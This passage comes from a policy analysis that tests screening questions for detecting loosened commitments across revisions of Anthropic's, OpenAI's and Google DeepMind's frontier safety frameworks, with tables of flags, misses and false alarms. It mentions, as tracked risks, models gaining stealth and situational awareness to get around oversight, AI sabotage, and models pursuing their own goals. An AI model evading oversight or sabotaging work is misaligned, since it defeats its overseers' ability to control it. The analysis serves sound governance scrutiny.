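OpenAI has done fine-tuning where the new text does call for it. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, it tested whether a malicious user could fine-tune the model to reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, limited to ones that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days.

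OpenAI's list omits another change to testing. Under the 2023 text, the company would test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Version 2 requires tests before deployment, and tests during development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk. OpenAI could now triple a model's effective compute without testing it during training. OpenAI said it was putting more emphasis on automated tests because it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run. That is a good reason to stop relying on compute alone to trigger tests, but it supports adding a second trigger rather than removing the first.

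### Google DeepMind's testing schedule

In version 1.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind was "aiming to evaluate" its models after every six-fold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By the same calculation as for Anthropic, a model could gain up to 7.9-fold between tests. Version 2.0 gives no numerical testing intervals. Google DeepMind wrote that it intended to test its most powerful frontier models "regularly" and might test more often if progress made its safety buffer inadequate.

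The detection question flags the loss of the numbers, since "regularly" could mean once a year. By the strict definition, this is a false alarm, because the old schedule was only an aim and a company that tested after eight months would have broken no requirement. The schedule may never have applied to a model, because Google DeepMind planned to implement the first framework by early 2025 and replaced it on 4 February. Even so, a reviewer should not dismiss this flag as quickly as most false alarms, because removing the numbers left outsiders with almost nothing to check the company's behaviour against.

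Version 2.0 loosens the framework by narrowing which models are tested. Version 1.0 said that Google DeepMind tests frontier models periodically, while version 2.0 covers only the most powerful ones and any that might show an exceptional jump in capability. A frontier model in neither group could go untested under version 2.0.

### Tracked Capability Levels as a control

The answer to a good detection question should be "no" when a developer starts looking for danger earlier. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework is a test of this because it introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the Critical ones and mark significant rather than severe risk. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company must assess the remaining risk of any model that reaches this level, including some that it could previously have passed as below the critical level. The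 new weapons level does not make the existing tests rarer or easier, so the answer is "no".

The other new level covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to understand its circumstances and get around oversight. In version 2.0, two Critical levels covered this danger, and Google DeepMind had to set alert thresholds that would warn it before a model reached either. In version 3.1, the danger has only a Tracked level, and Google DeepMind promises alert thresholds only for Critical levels. It will still test how close a model is to the Tracked level, but a model could now approach that level without setting off an alert fixed in advance, so the margin for this ability is weaker than in version 2.0. A reader who read only the words "new capability levels" in the change list would have missed this.

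Version 3.1 is also firmer than "regularly" on timing. Google DeepMind must assess each new frontier model before its first external release, apart from low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It reassesses later versions if their abilities have risen enough to undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. It compares each version with the last one that was fully assessed, so small improvements are counted together. Version 3.1 sets no fixed date for retesting an unchanged model as its users build better tools around it.

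### Flags, misses and false alarms

| Change | Case that the new text allows and the old one did not | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.0: testing interval | Testing after five months | Correct flag |
| RSP 2.0: 1% rule | Stopping at 0.1% because attackers would spend no more | Correct flag |
| RSP 2.0: six-fold buffer | Letting a model come closer to a threshold before acting | Correct flag |
| RSP 2.0: fixed tests | Arguing that a model is safe despite a bad result on a set test | Correct flag |
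| RSP 2.1: next level's tests | Training an ASL-3 model with no ASL-4 test defined | Correct flag |
| OpenAI version 2: fine-tuned models | Releasing a model without testing specially trained versions | Correct flag |
| OpenAI version 2: doubled compute | Tripling effective compute in training without a test | Correct flag |
| OpenAI version 2: automated tests first | None, since the old text did not require expert-led tests | False alarm |
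| OpenAI version 2: audits of the tests | Releasing a model with no outside audit | Miss |
| Google DeepMind 2.0: numerical schedule | None, since the numbers were an aim | False alarm |
| Google DeepMind 2.0: models covered | Leaving a less powerful frontier model untested | Correct flag |
| Google DeepMind 3.1: new weapons level | None | Correctly silent |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.1: stealth | Setting no alert ahead of the level | Correct flag |

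The answer is also "yes" for persuasion, because OpenAI stopped testing models for persuasion before release when it dropped the category. This question doesn't detect a change to audits, because an audit checks a test without changing any of the test's four parts, so the oversight question has to cover that change.

Most of these loosenings, such as the change from three months to five, are easy to establish. Judging whether a dangerous model is now more likely to go unnoticed is much harder, and the wording helps less here than it does with safeguards or thresholds. That judgment requires knowing how much fine-tuning adds to a model that already never refuses and has good tools, or whether two rushed tests would fail in the same way. Even the four-fold trigger depends on effective compute, a measure that Anthropic calls an open research question and may replace. METR made 17 recommendations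 for a single set of tests, which suggests that specialists can find much to improve even in other specialists' careful work.

A board member or journalist can flag a change that may hide a dangerous capability, but to judge it they will need help from someone who has run capability tests, and that person will need results that usually only the developer has. For most of these changes, the most useful request is a trial of the old and new methods on the same model. If OpenAI had published one for fine-tuned models in April 2025, readers could have seen how much capability the new tests miss.

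## Does it let a commitment lapse or become an aim?

The conditions question is about how firmly a developer has bound itself, and it flags both new exceptions to a duty and softer wording of the duty.

Changing one verb can turn a commitment into an aim. If "will" becomes "aim to" in "We will test every new model for help with cyberattacks before release", a developer could release an untested model and still say it had meant to test it. Keeping "will" but adding "unless a competitor has already released a similar model" can give the developer much the same freedom. Neither change alters the test or the threshold, so a reader who checked only those would miss both changes.

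The conditions question only works when the new text keeps some form of the duty. If a developer deletes the duty entirely, the answer here is "no", and a reviewer has to find the deletion with one of the other questions.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI added an exception of this kind in April 2025. Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI can lower the safeguards it requires for a type of capability if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It reasons that such a model raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. OpenAI may lower them only if it:

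- rigorously confirms that this has happened
- judges that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- stays more protective than the other company and shares information to support that claim.

Outsiders can easily check only the public acknowledgement. OpenAI does the rigorous confirmation itself and sets no standard of proof for it, even though most of a rival's safeguards are confidential and therefore hard to confirm. The promise to stay more protective is a real limit, but it depends on the least careful company. One reckless release could meet the condition even if every other developer kept strong safeguards.

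OpenAI could keep its model safer than a rival's and still increase the overall risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers get dangerous help from OpenAI's model in 1% of attempts and from the rival's in 40%. OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards until its own figure is 30%, which is still better than the rival's. If attackers only use the model with the weaker safeguards, nothing has changed. But if they try both models and the outcomes are independent, their chance of success with at least one rises from 41% (1 − 0.99 × 0.60) to 58% (1 − 0.70 × 0.60). Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself assesses whether that condition is met.

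The four conditions do not apply when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI has the group consider the baseline risk from other companies' models in that judgement. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards as sufficient because a rival's model already offers the same help, without announcing an adjustment.

OpenAI's change log presents the clause as part of an effort to "clarify" its focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk its own models add to what already exists. The idea is sensible, because if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, strict limits on one company's model may hinder honest users more than they stop attackers. The clause still loosens the framework, since OpenAI can now release a model with weaker safeguards than it would have required if the rival had behaved better.

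### Similar clauses at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP already had a narrow exception based on rivals' actions. According to GovAI, it allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework widened the exception six months before OpenAI wrote its own. The exception now required only that a rival had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. None of the eleven changelog headings for version 2.0 mentions the wider exception.

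The wording was in a footnote to the rule on how Anthropic changes its policy, so it may have been a warning about a future revision rather than an exception that Anthropic could use immediately. The answer is "yes" because a reader can't rule out the exception.

Google DeepMind takes rivals into account at two points in version 3.0 of its framework. When it judges whether a model is safe enough to deploy, it may consider whether similarly capable public models have weaker protections. It may also accept a lower level of security than it recommends if other developers apply that level to similar models. In version 2.0, it had already warned more broadly that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. The newer wording is more specific, but it is hard to find a case that only the newer wording allows.

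| | RSP 2.0 | OpenAI version 2 | Google DeepMind 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival has done | Passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to | Developed or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Released a similar model with weaker protections, or applied lower security |
| How low the developer may go | No stated limit | Just above the rival | For security, level with other developers |
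| What it owes the public | An admission of the overall risk, and a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate | An acknowledgement, with supporting information | Nothing specific to this case |

As written, OpenAI's clause sets the strictest limits of the three on when the company may use it and how far the company may go. Only Anthropic's clause required the company to seek regulation.

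### What Anthropic replaced in version 3.0

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a firm rule with an exception. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would pause training any model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. If it could not protect a model's weights even with interim measures, it would delete them. It would also describe the safeguards for each new threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

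Version 3.0 replaced this system with a table that pairs Anthropic's own plans with recommendations for the whole industry. It covers four dangers.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of others | What it recommends for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly likelier to cause a catastrophe |
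| New chemical and biological weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Protection against well-resourced attackers |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Describe the risk and its monitoring in Risk Reports | A strong argument that its systems will not commit such sabotage |
| Automated research | Run ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, and assess its models' alignment | Protection against top-tier states and against malicious insiders, including the chief executive |

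The two columns differ most for automated research. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security, which protects against theft by states, for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. In version 3.0, Anthropic only recommends that kind of protection. Its own plan includes research into better security but does not require the company to reach a particular level.

The change for new weapons is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic had written in version 2.2 only that it "expect[ed]" the higher threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards.

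Anthropic also gave up defining future safety levels by lists of controls, which it now considers "overly rigid". It had never written such a list for ASL-4 or above, and says it deliberately left those levels largely undefined. So it dropped a promise to work out the safeguards in advance. It still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections or replace them with equally strong ones, and GovAI stresses that the rewrite did not lower any protection already in place.

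In return, Anthropic took on two new duties. It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and it must grade and report its own progress. It doesn't have to reach the goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", though it says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier just because it failed to meet it.

Anthropic's other duty is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, explain whether the benefits justify it, and say so when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If Anthropic goes ahead mainly because competitors already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

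Anthropic used to promise to keep risk below an acceptable level. It can now proceed with a high level of risk if it explains why the benefits justify the risk.

### When Anthropic would still delay

In Appendix A of version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations that depend on its competitors. In one, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close to having one. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then delay until its own protections were at least as good.

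The table compares the old and new rules for a highly capable model whose safeguards are not ready.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Hold back | Delay until the safeguards are ready or the lead is gone |
| Every close rival has shown strong safeguards | Hold back | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| One close rival has weak safeguards | Hold back, unless Anthropic lowers its requirements under the footnote | No duty to delay |
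| Nobody knows how good a close rival's safeguards are | Hold back | No duty to delay |

The new rule is looser in the last two rows. These also seem the most likely situations, since companies keep many details of their safeguards secret and several are competing to build similar models. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. That uncertainty did not remove Anthropic's duty under the old rule, but it leaves Anthropic free to continue under the new one.

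Requiring evidence about every close competitor also makes the second row's conditions hard to meet. If there were five such competitors and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have strong evidence about all five only about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). The promise in the first row is limited in another way, because delaying uses up a lead. A company four months ahead could delay for at most four months before its rivals caught up.

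Both promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, which version 3.0 defines in practice by the threshold for automated AI research. Appendix A would not require Anthropic to delay a model that could help an expert team design a new biological weapon but did little to speed up AI research, even if the company were years ahead of every other developer.

The appendix matters in practice because Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the research threshold. Whether Anthropic must delay anything still depends on what it knows about its competitors.

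Anthropic also promises in the appendix to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, though Anthropic won't necessarily delay a model to do so. GovAI calls this a valuable addition and encourages other companies to copy it.

### All five questions on a complete rewrite

Each of the five questions flags version 3.0. The table gives one example for each.

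| Question | Provision in version 2.2 | Nearest text in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | ASL-4 security for a model that dramatically accelerates AI progress | A recommendation to the industry |
| Thresholds | A threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job | None |
| Detection | A full assessment after fourfold growth in effective compute, on models without their safety training | Evaluations for Risk Reports, with no compute trigger or set method |
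| Conditions | Pausing training until the required security is ready | Delay in two situations |
| Oversight | Notifying the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 safeguards | None |

Besides adding reporting duties, the revised RSP changes when Anthropic must test its models. Anthropic can now train a model with five times the effective compute of the last one it tested thoroughly, and the RSP does not require a new assessment at that point. Anthropic may still test more often than the policy requires.

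A reviewer learns little about a complete rewrite from five "yes" answers, because almost any rewrite this large would get them. The list of individual changes is more useful, but compiling it requires matching the old text to the new, and some provisions match only partly.

One of these is the written case, required by version 2.2, that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic must regularly publish Risk Reports, which cover many of the same topics. But a Risk Report can conclude that the risk is high, so it doesn't fully replace a document that had to show Anthropic had dealt with it.

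Other provisions appear in only one of the two versions. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to rehearse emergencies, including a pause in training, and version 3.0 does not. Version 3.0 adds the Roadmap and a promise to match a competitor's better safeguards. The screening questions cover only what a developer removed, so a reviewer has to weigh these additions separately.

### Anthropic's case for the change

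Anthropic's argument combines points from the policy and from the announcement that came with it:

1. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, not on one company.
2. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research.
3. One company may be unable to meet the strictest safeguards alone.
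4. Tests do not show clearly enough that a model is dangerous to persuade other companies or governments to act.
5. It is better to admit these problems than to keep promises that the company won't be able to honour.

The point about shared danger is hard to dispute, but the point about pausing is a prediction, and Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". The harm from pausing would depend on how long the pause lasts and who is close behind. A company that stopped for a month could probably still do useful research afterwards, while one that stopped for two years might not. Even if the prediction is right, it supports an exception for careless rivals, which Anthropic already had. It does not justify letting Anthropic continue when it doesn't know what its rivals are doing.

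Anthropic supports its claim about strict safeguards by citing a report on protecting model weights from RAND, a research institute. RAND calls its highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible" and says that reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. But in version 3.0 Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4, one level lower, and GovAI treats SL4 as the equivalent of the old ASL-4 standard. The quotation is therefore better evidence for giving up on SL5 than for dropping the requirement Anthropic actually had. SL4 might also be out of reach for one company in the time available, but Anthropic would need other evidence to show that.

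Anthropic has better evidence that its tests are inconclusive. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Anthropic adds that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

The threshold for AI research has the same problem. Two weeks before publishing version 3.0, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but warned that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

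Weak evidence makes a government harder to persuade without making a model any safer. The old policy already required stronger safeguards in cases of doubt, and Anthropic, which applied them in May 2025, considers the burden reasonable. The main difficulty is that the same caution at the next level might have meant a long pause, which Anthropic did not expect to change anyone else's behaviour.

The argument about honesty is the most persuasive. Anthropic could have kept the old promises and defined ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet, but rejected this because it would "undermine the intended spirit of the RSP". GovAI adds that burdensome consequences had given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. A policy with milder consequences may produce more candid reports. Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 fits this, though the company was preparing to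 sell shares at the time, which also gave it legal reasons to be candid.

### What the critics say

GovAI initially reacted badly to the rewrite but became more positive after studying it. It worried mainly that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model whose risks are unacceptable. Anthropic would have damaged its reputation by breaking its old promise to pause, while a pause would have shown the world that it took the danger seriously. GovAI doubts that disclosing unacceptable risk in a Risk Report would cause the same alarm. It gives this objection less weight than it otherwise would because it never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and because the old promise had an exception.

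Anthropic's account of the RSP's successes strengthens the objection. Anthropic says the need to comply with ASL-3 led it to build better systems for blocking dangerous requests, because it had made those safeguards a condition of launching new models. The Roadmap is meant to create similar pressure, but missing one of its goals doesn't stop a launch.

The Roadmap's early record does not settle the question. Within five weeks, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals, which were to launch some security research projects and to finish an internal report on data retention. It also reported replacing one of them with more detailed goals. Meeting these goals is useful, but starting a security project is much easier than stopping a foreign state from stealing a model.

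According to GovAI, Anthropic did not correct people who believed that its promise to pause was binding. The policy set out the commitment on its first page without mentioning the exception, which was in a footnote near the end.

GovAI worries that the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's RSP may treat its rewrite as permission to weaken their own promises, especially about pausing, without adding anything like Risk Reports. Developers do copy one another. OpenAI noted in 2025 that its new Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports paralleled Anthropic's. OpenAI's competitor clause also came six months after Anthropic widened its own, although the order doesn't prove copying.

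There is little evidence since February 2026. Google DeepMind published its next version two months after Anthropic's rewrite and raised its security standard, which does not fit GovAI's concern. But companies may take longer than two months to respond, and OpenAI has not finished its next version. If OpenAI drops its rule on halting development at the Critical level and cites the need to keep pace with rivals, GovAI's concern will look well founded.

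GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have added minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's goals, and required board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Neither would require Anthropic to pause while its competitors carried on, so the argument about competition doesn't justify leaving them out. GovAI also argues that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic is largely evaluating itself.

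On balance, Anthropic has a good case for changing a promise it did not expect to keep, but a weaker case for changing it as much as it did. An exception for rivals known to be careless, with a duty to hold back in all other cases, would have dealt with the competition problem and kept more of the old commitment.

### A sentence about pausing in version 3.1

Five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic added a sentence to Appendix A about situations the appendix does not cover, in which it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer. It also wrote that its commitments about competitors do not prevent it from being more cautious.

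The answer is "no". The right comparison is with version 3.0, which imposed no duty to pause in these situations, so there was no commitment left to turn into an aim. Anthropic says that it was already free to pause and only wanted to make this clearer. A reader looking for soft wording might well flag the change, since "would strongly consider" is far weaker than "will" and Anthropic had promised to pause in version 2.2. But that would be a false alarm, and counting it as a loosening would count the change in version 3.0 twice.

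The sentence does not tighten the policy either, because Anthropic could briefly consider a pause, decide against it and still comply fully. The wording is still in version 3.4.

### Flags, misses and false alarms

| Change | Case that the new text allows and the old one did not | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.0: wider exception for rivals | Lowering safeguards because a rival is about to pass a threshold without them | Correct flag |
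| RSP 2.0: security at the software checkpoint | Reaching it with ASL-3 security unfinished, since Anthropic only "aim[s]" to be close | Correct flag |
| OpenAI version 2: competitor clause | Weakening safeguards after a rival's careless release | Correct flag |
| OpenAI version 2: baseline risk | Accepting weaker safeguards because a rival's model offers the same help | Correct flag |
| Google DeepMind 3.0: rivals' protections | None, since version 2.0 already had a broader condition | False alarm |
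| RSP 3.0: pausing | Continuing to train when a close rival has weak safeguards | Correct flag |
| RSP 3.0: ASL-4 security for automated research | Leaving weights open to theft by a state | Correct flag |
| RSP 3.0: ASL-4 safeguards for new weapons | None, since they were an expectation | False alarm |
| RSP 3.0: describing safeguards in advance | Training a model at a new threshold with no safeguards specified | Miss |
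| RSP 3.0: emergency rehearsals | Never practising a pause in training | Miss |
| RSP 3.0: Roadmap | None | Correctly silent |
| RSP 3.1: considering a pause | None | Correctly silent |

Both missed changes are deletions that left no trace in the new text. The safeguards question catches the removal of Anthropic's promise to describe safeguards in advance, because Anthropic can now choose them later. It may not catch the removal of the rehearsals, because they prepare staff to use safeguards but do not themselves protect a model.

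The false alarms occurred because the earlier wording was already so loose that there was little left to weaken. The Google DeepMind false alarm is the harder one to spot because the broader condition was in the introduction to version 2.0, far from the rules it qualified.

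## Does it change who decides and who can see?

The oversight question has two parts. Does the revision move a decision to fewer people, or to people less independent of management? Do staff, outside reviewers or the public get less information, or get it later?

As with thresholds, the answer is "yes" whichever way a change goes, and the two parts then show a reviewer which way that was.

Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers give a usable standard of independence. A reviewer may have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone there, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its success. Few insiders would meet this standard, but a director is usually more independent than an officer who reports to the chief executive.

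Changing who decides can matter even if every threshold and safeguard stays the same. Suppose a framework forbids a release until the safeguards are "adequate", and a revision moves that judgement from the board to the chief executive. A chief executive who has promised customers a launch date may accept evidence that the board would have rejected. Who decides matters more now that developers have replaced fixed rules with judgements.

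### Anthropic's Board stops approving tests

Before version 2.0 of the RSP, Anthropic's Board approved capability tests in advance. Version 2.0 ended fixed tests and moved that decision from the Board to management, so the change is flagged under the oversight question as well as the detection question.

Anthropic said its best tests changed too often for this to be practical, and its review of the policy's first year described one such change. Anthropic had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for autonomy with a test it considered better, and it conceded that the old policy could be read as requiring a policy update as well.

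The Board's approval probably added little technical scrutiny, since few directors know how to design a biology test. But it committed Anthropic to a test before anyone knew the result. Anthropic could have let its staff choose the tasks and still required the Board to approve the score that would count as worrying.

Version 2.0 also widened the duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee. Under version 3.4, this officer can propose changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives reports of violations. This gives one person a lot of authority, which Anthropic limits by letting staff report violations to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and by sending complaints about the officer to at least one Board member. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, though the review covers procedure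 and not whether the decisions were good.

In version 2.0, Anthropic also added internal critique and outside expert input to its assessments, and promised a public page with overviews of them. These are gains, but the revision is still flagged for the loss of the Board's approval, because the experts can only comment, whereas the Board could refuse.

### New powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust

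In April 2026, version 3.2 strengthened oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly and get its approval for the choice of reviewers.

The power over reviewers is useful because a company that chooses its own reviewer can choose a lenient one. The power to request a review is also useful, because Anthropic otherwise has to arrange one only for a significantly redacted report on a highly capable model.

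Neither power lets the Trust stop a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report before sending it to the Board and the Trust. An outside reviewer receives the report within a week after the Trust does and has 30 days to comment, so the Trust may wait 37 days for the comments. The Trust may also ask for a private review, which the public would not see. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing external reviews before the Board and the Trust consider a report, but does not yet require it.

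The oversight question flags all three changes, and all three flags are false alarms.

### Four changes to Risk Reports in version 3.4

Version 3.4, best known for its new AI research threshold, also made four changes to who sees what in a Risk Report, and when.

**Fewer staff see the full report.** Anthropic used to share the unredacted report with all staff who had regular clearance. It must now share it with at least 200 employees, and the other cleared staff get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic explained that some information is both "material to our risk assessment" and too sensitive to share widely in a growing company.

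This is a loosening, though it may improve security because fewer people could leak the full version. Fewer employees can check the public version against the full one, a check that Anthropic mentions in its rules on redaction. Suppose only one employee in a thousand would recognise a particular flaw. If 2,000 people read the report, the chance that at least one would notice is 86%. With 200 readers chosen at random, it is 18%. Anthropic could do much better than random selection by choosing the right 200, but the policy does not specify who chooses them or how.

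**Anthropic's reports can now leave out up to the last 30 days before publication.** Each report covers the company's models and activities up to a "coverage date" within that period. Anthropic expects this to make reports more thorough, because staff will not have to add last-minute developments. But it also loosens the requirement, since Anthropic can leave out a model it released two weeks before publication. With reports up to six months apart, something that happens just after the coverage date might not appear in one for almost seven months. The delay matters less for big advances, because Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

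**Anthropic must mark each redaction in the public version**, and it aims to give a brief reason for each. The flag is a false alarm because this change strengthens the policy, although Anthropic's previous report already met the standard.

**Outside reviewers may divide the sections among themselves**, as long as each section has at least one reviewer. Anthropic calls this a clarification. If the old text required one reviewer to read everything, the change loosens the requirement, because there may now be nobody outside the company who sees the whole argument. A specialist in automated research might accept an assumption about security that a security specialist would reject.

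Adding these up to a single verdict on version 3.4 would hide the fact that staff lost access while the public gained some.

### OpenAI's Board has to ask

Almost the same people at OpenAI make the decisions in both versions of its framework, but what everyone else receives changes more.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | The Preparedness team | No named team |
| Advises | The Safety Advisory Group | The Safety Advisory Group |
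| Decides | OpenAI Leadership, meaning "the CEO or a person designated by them" | The same |
| Can reverse the decision | The Board | The Board |
| What directors receive | Monthly reports, and documents without having to ask | "visibility into processes" for a Board committee, which can require reports |
| What staff can see | Reports and decisions, with some redactions | A summary, on request |
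| Outside checks | Independent audits of tests and safeguards | Third-party testing if OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible |
| What the public sees | No general promise | Test results and reasons for major deployments |

The Board's power to reverse a decision is less useful if directors do not know about the decision. In 2023, OpenAI promised that the Board would receive documents "without needing to proactively ask". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) has no such promise. OpenAI also dropped a commitment to consult the Board when appointing members of the Safety Advisory Group.

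Removing the audit requirement is the clearest loosening. The old text left the timing to the Safety Advisory Group but required qualified outsiders to reproduce the test results or review the methods. Under the new text, OpenAI can release a model without any outside check if it decides the model does not warrant one. The detection question did not flag this change.

The 2023 framework committed OpenAI to having a dedicated Preparedness team for research and monitoring. Version 2 dropped that commitment. This mattered in July 2026 because, when OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the framework, as The Next Web reported, the framework no longer required it to have one.

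OpenAI now promises the public more information, and employees have gained a stated route for reporting violations. But OpenAI usually publishes the information alongside a release, when it is too late for a reader to prevent the release. In its change log, OpenAI described its changes to decision-making as an effort to "clarify the governance process" and did not mention what the Board and staff had lost.

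### Google DeepMind's unnamed decision-makers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) named no decision-maker. The company wrote only that it was exploring when to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies".

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) was much more specific. When a model reached an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve the company's response plan, such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was carrying out the framework. Google DeepMind (2025) said that this council made recommendations and was led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company.

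All three names are gone from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025). That alone is not a loosening, because they were only examples and the company could already have used another body. But three other edits did loosen the text:

- The company no longer requires any governance body to approve a response plan.
- An "appropriate governance function" judges the safety case for a release, where version 2.0 had a "corporate governance body". A function could be one department or even one official.
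- The AGI Safety Council no longer has to review how the company applies the framework. Unnamed bodies review a yearly assessment instead, which is firmer on timing but vaguer about who is responsible.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added a section on its governance structure. The section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures" but still does not name a body. It does not change who decides, so the answer is "no".

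Google's *Progress Report* (2026) names the body that approves model releases, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum. It also describes an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which advises on long-term risks. Google does not say whether the forum is the "appropriate governance function" in the framework. It could also give the forum's job to someone else without revising the framework, which would leave no revision to test with the oversight question.

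### Who can approve a revision

The people who approve a revision can change every other rule, including the rules about oversight.

| Developer | Who proposes or reviews it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose it | The Board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group reviews it and makes a recommendation | OpenAI Leadership, though the Board may reverse the decision |
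| Google DeepMind | "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review it | Not stated |

Anthropic has the strictest rule of the three because its Board must approve a revision before it takes effect. The Trust only has to be consulted, so under the policy the Board could take away the Trust's new powers over external review even if the Trust objected.

At OpenAI, the same person can approve a model's release and the rules that the release has to satisfy. The Board can intervene but is not required to vote. A team that wanted to change the 2023 framework had to submit the proposed wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. Version 2 dropped this requirement, so OpenAI could complete its current rewrite without anyone writing down the case against it.

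### Flags, misses and false alarms

| Change | Case that the new text allows and the old one did not | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.0: Board approval of tests | Using a test that the Board has not approved | Correct flag |
| RSP 2.0: Responsible Scaling Officer's wider duties | None | False alarm |
| RSP 2.0: internal critique and outside input | None | False alarm |
| RSP 3.0: notice to the US government | Not telling the government that a model needs more than ASL-2 safeguards | Correct flag |
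| RSP 3.2: the Trust's powers and briefings | None | False alarm |
| RSP 3.4: unredacted reports | Withholding one from an employee with regular clearance | Correct flag |
| RSP 3.4: coverage date | Leaving out a model released two weeks earlier | Correct flag |
| RSP 3.4: disclosing redactions | None | False alarm |
| RSP 3.4: several reviewers | Showing no single reviewer the whole report | Correct flag on one reading of the old text |
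| OpenAI version 2: Preparedness team | Having no dedicated team | Correct flag |
| OpenAI version 2: documents for the Board | Sending none until directors ask | Correct flag |
| OpenAI version 2: advisory group appointments | Appointing members without consulting the Board | Correct flag |
| OpenAI version 2: staff access | Giving staff only a summary | Correct flag |
| OpenAI version 2: audits of the tests | Releasing a model with no outside audit | Correct flag |
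| OpenAI version 2: case for a revision | Recording no evidence against it | Correct flag |
| OpenAI version 2: public disclosures | None | False alarm |
| OpenAI version 2: yearly safety drills | Holding none | Miss |
| Google DeepMind 2.0: councils named | None | False alarm |
| Google DeepMind 3.0: council names removed | None, since they were examples | False alarm |
| Google DeepMind 3.0: response plans | Using a plan that no governance body approved | Correct flag |
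| Google DeepMind 3.0: "body" to "function" | Leaving a safety case to one official | Correct flag |
| Google DeepMind 3.0: AGI Safety Council's review | Giving the review to another body | Correct flag |
| Google DeepMind 3.1: governance description | None | Correctly silent |

The question misses OpenAI's safety drills because a drill prepares people for an emergency without changing who decides or what they see.

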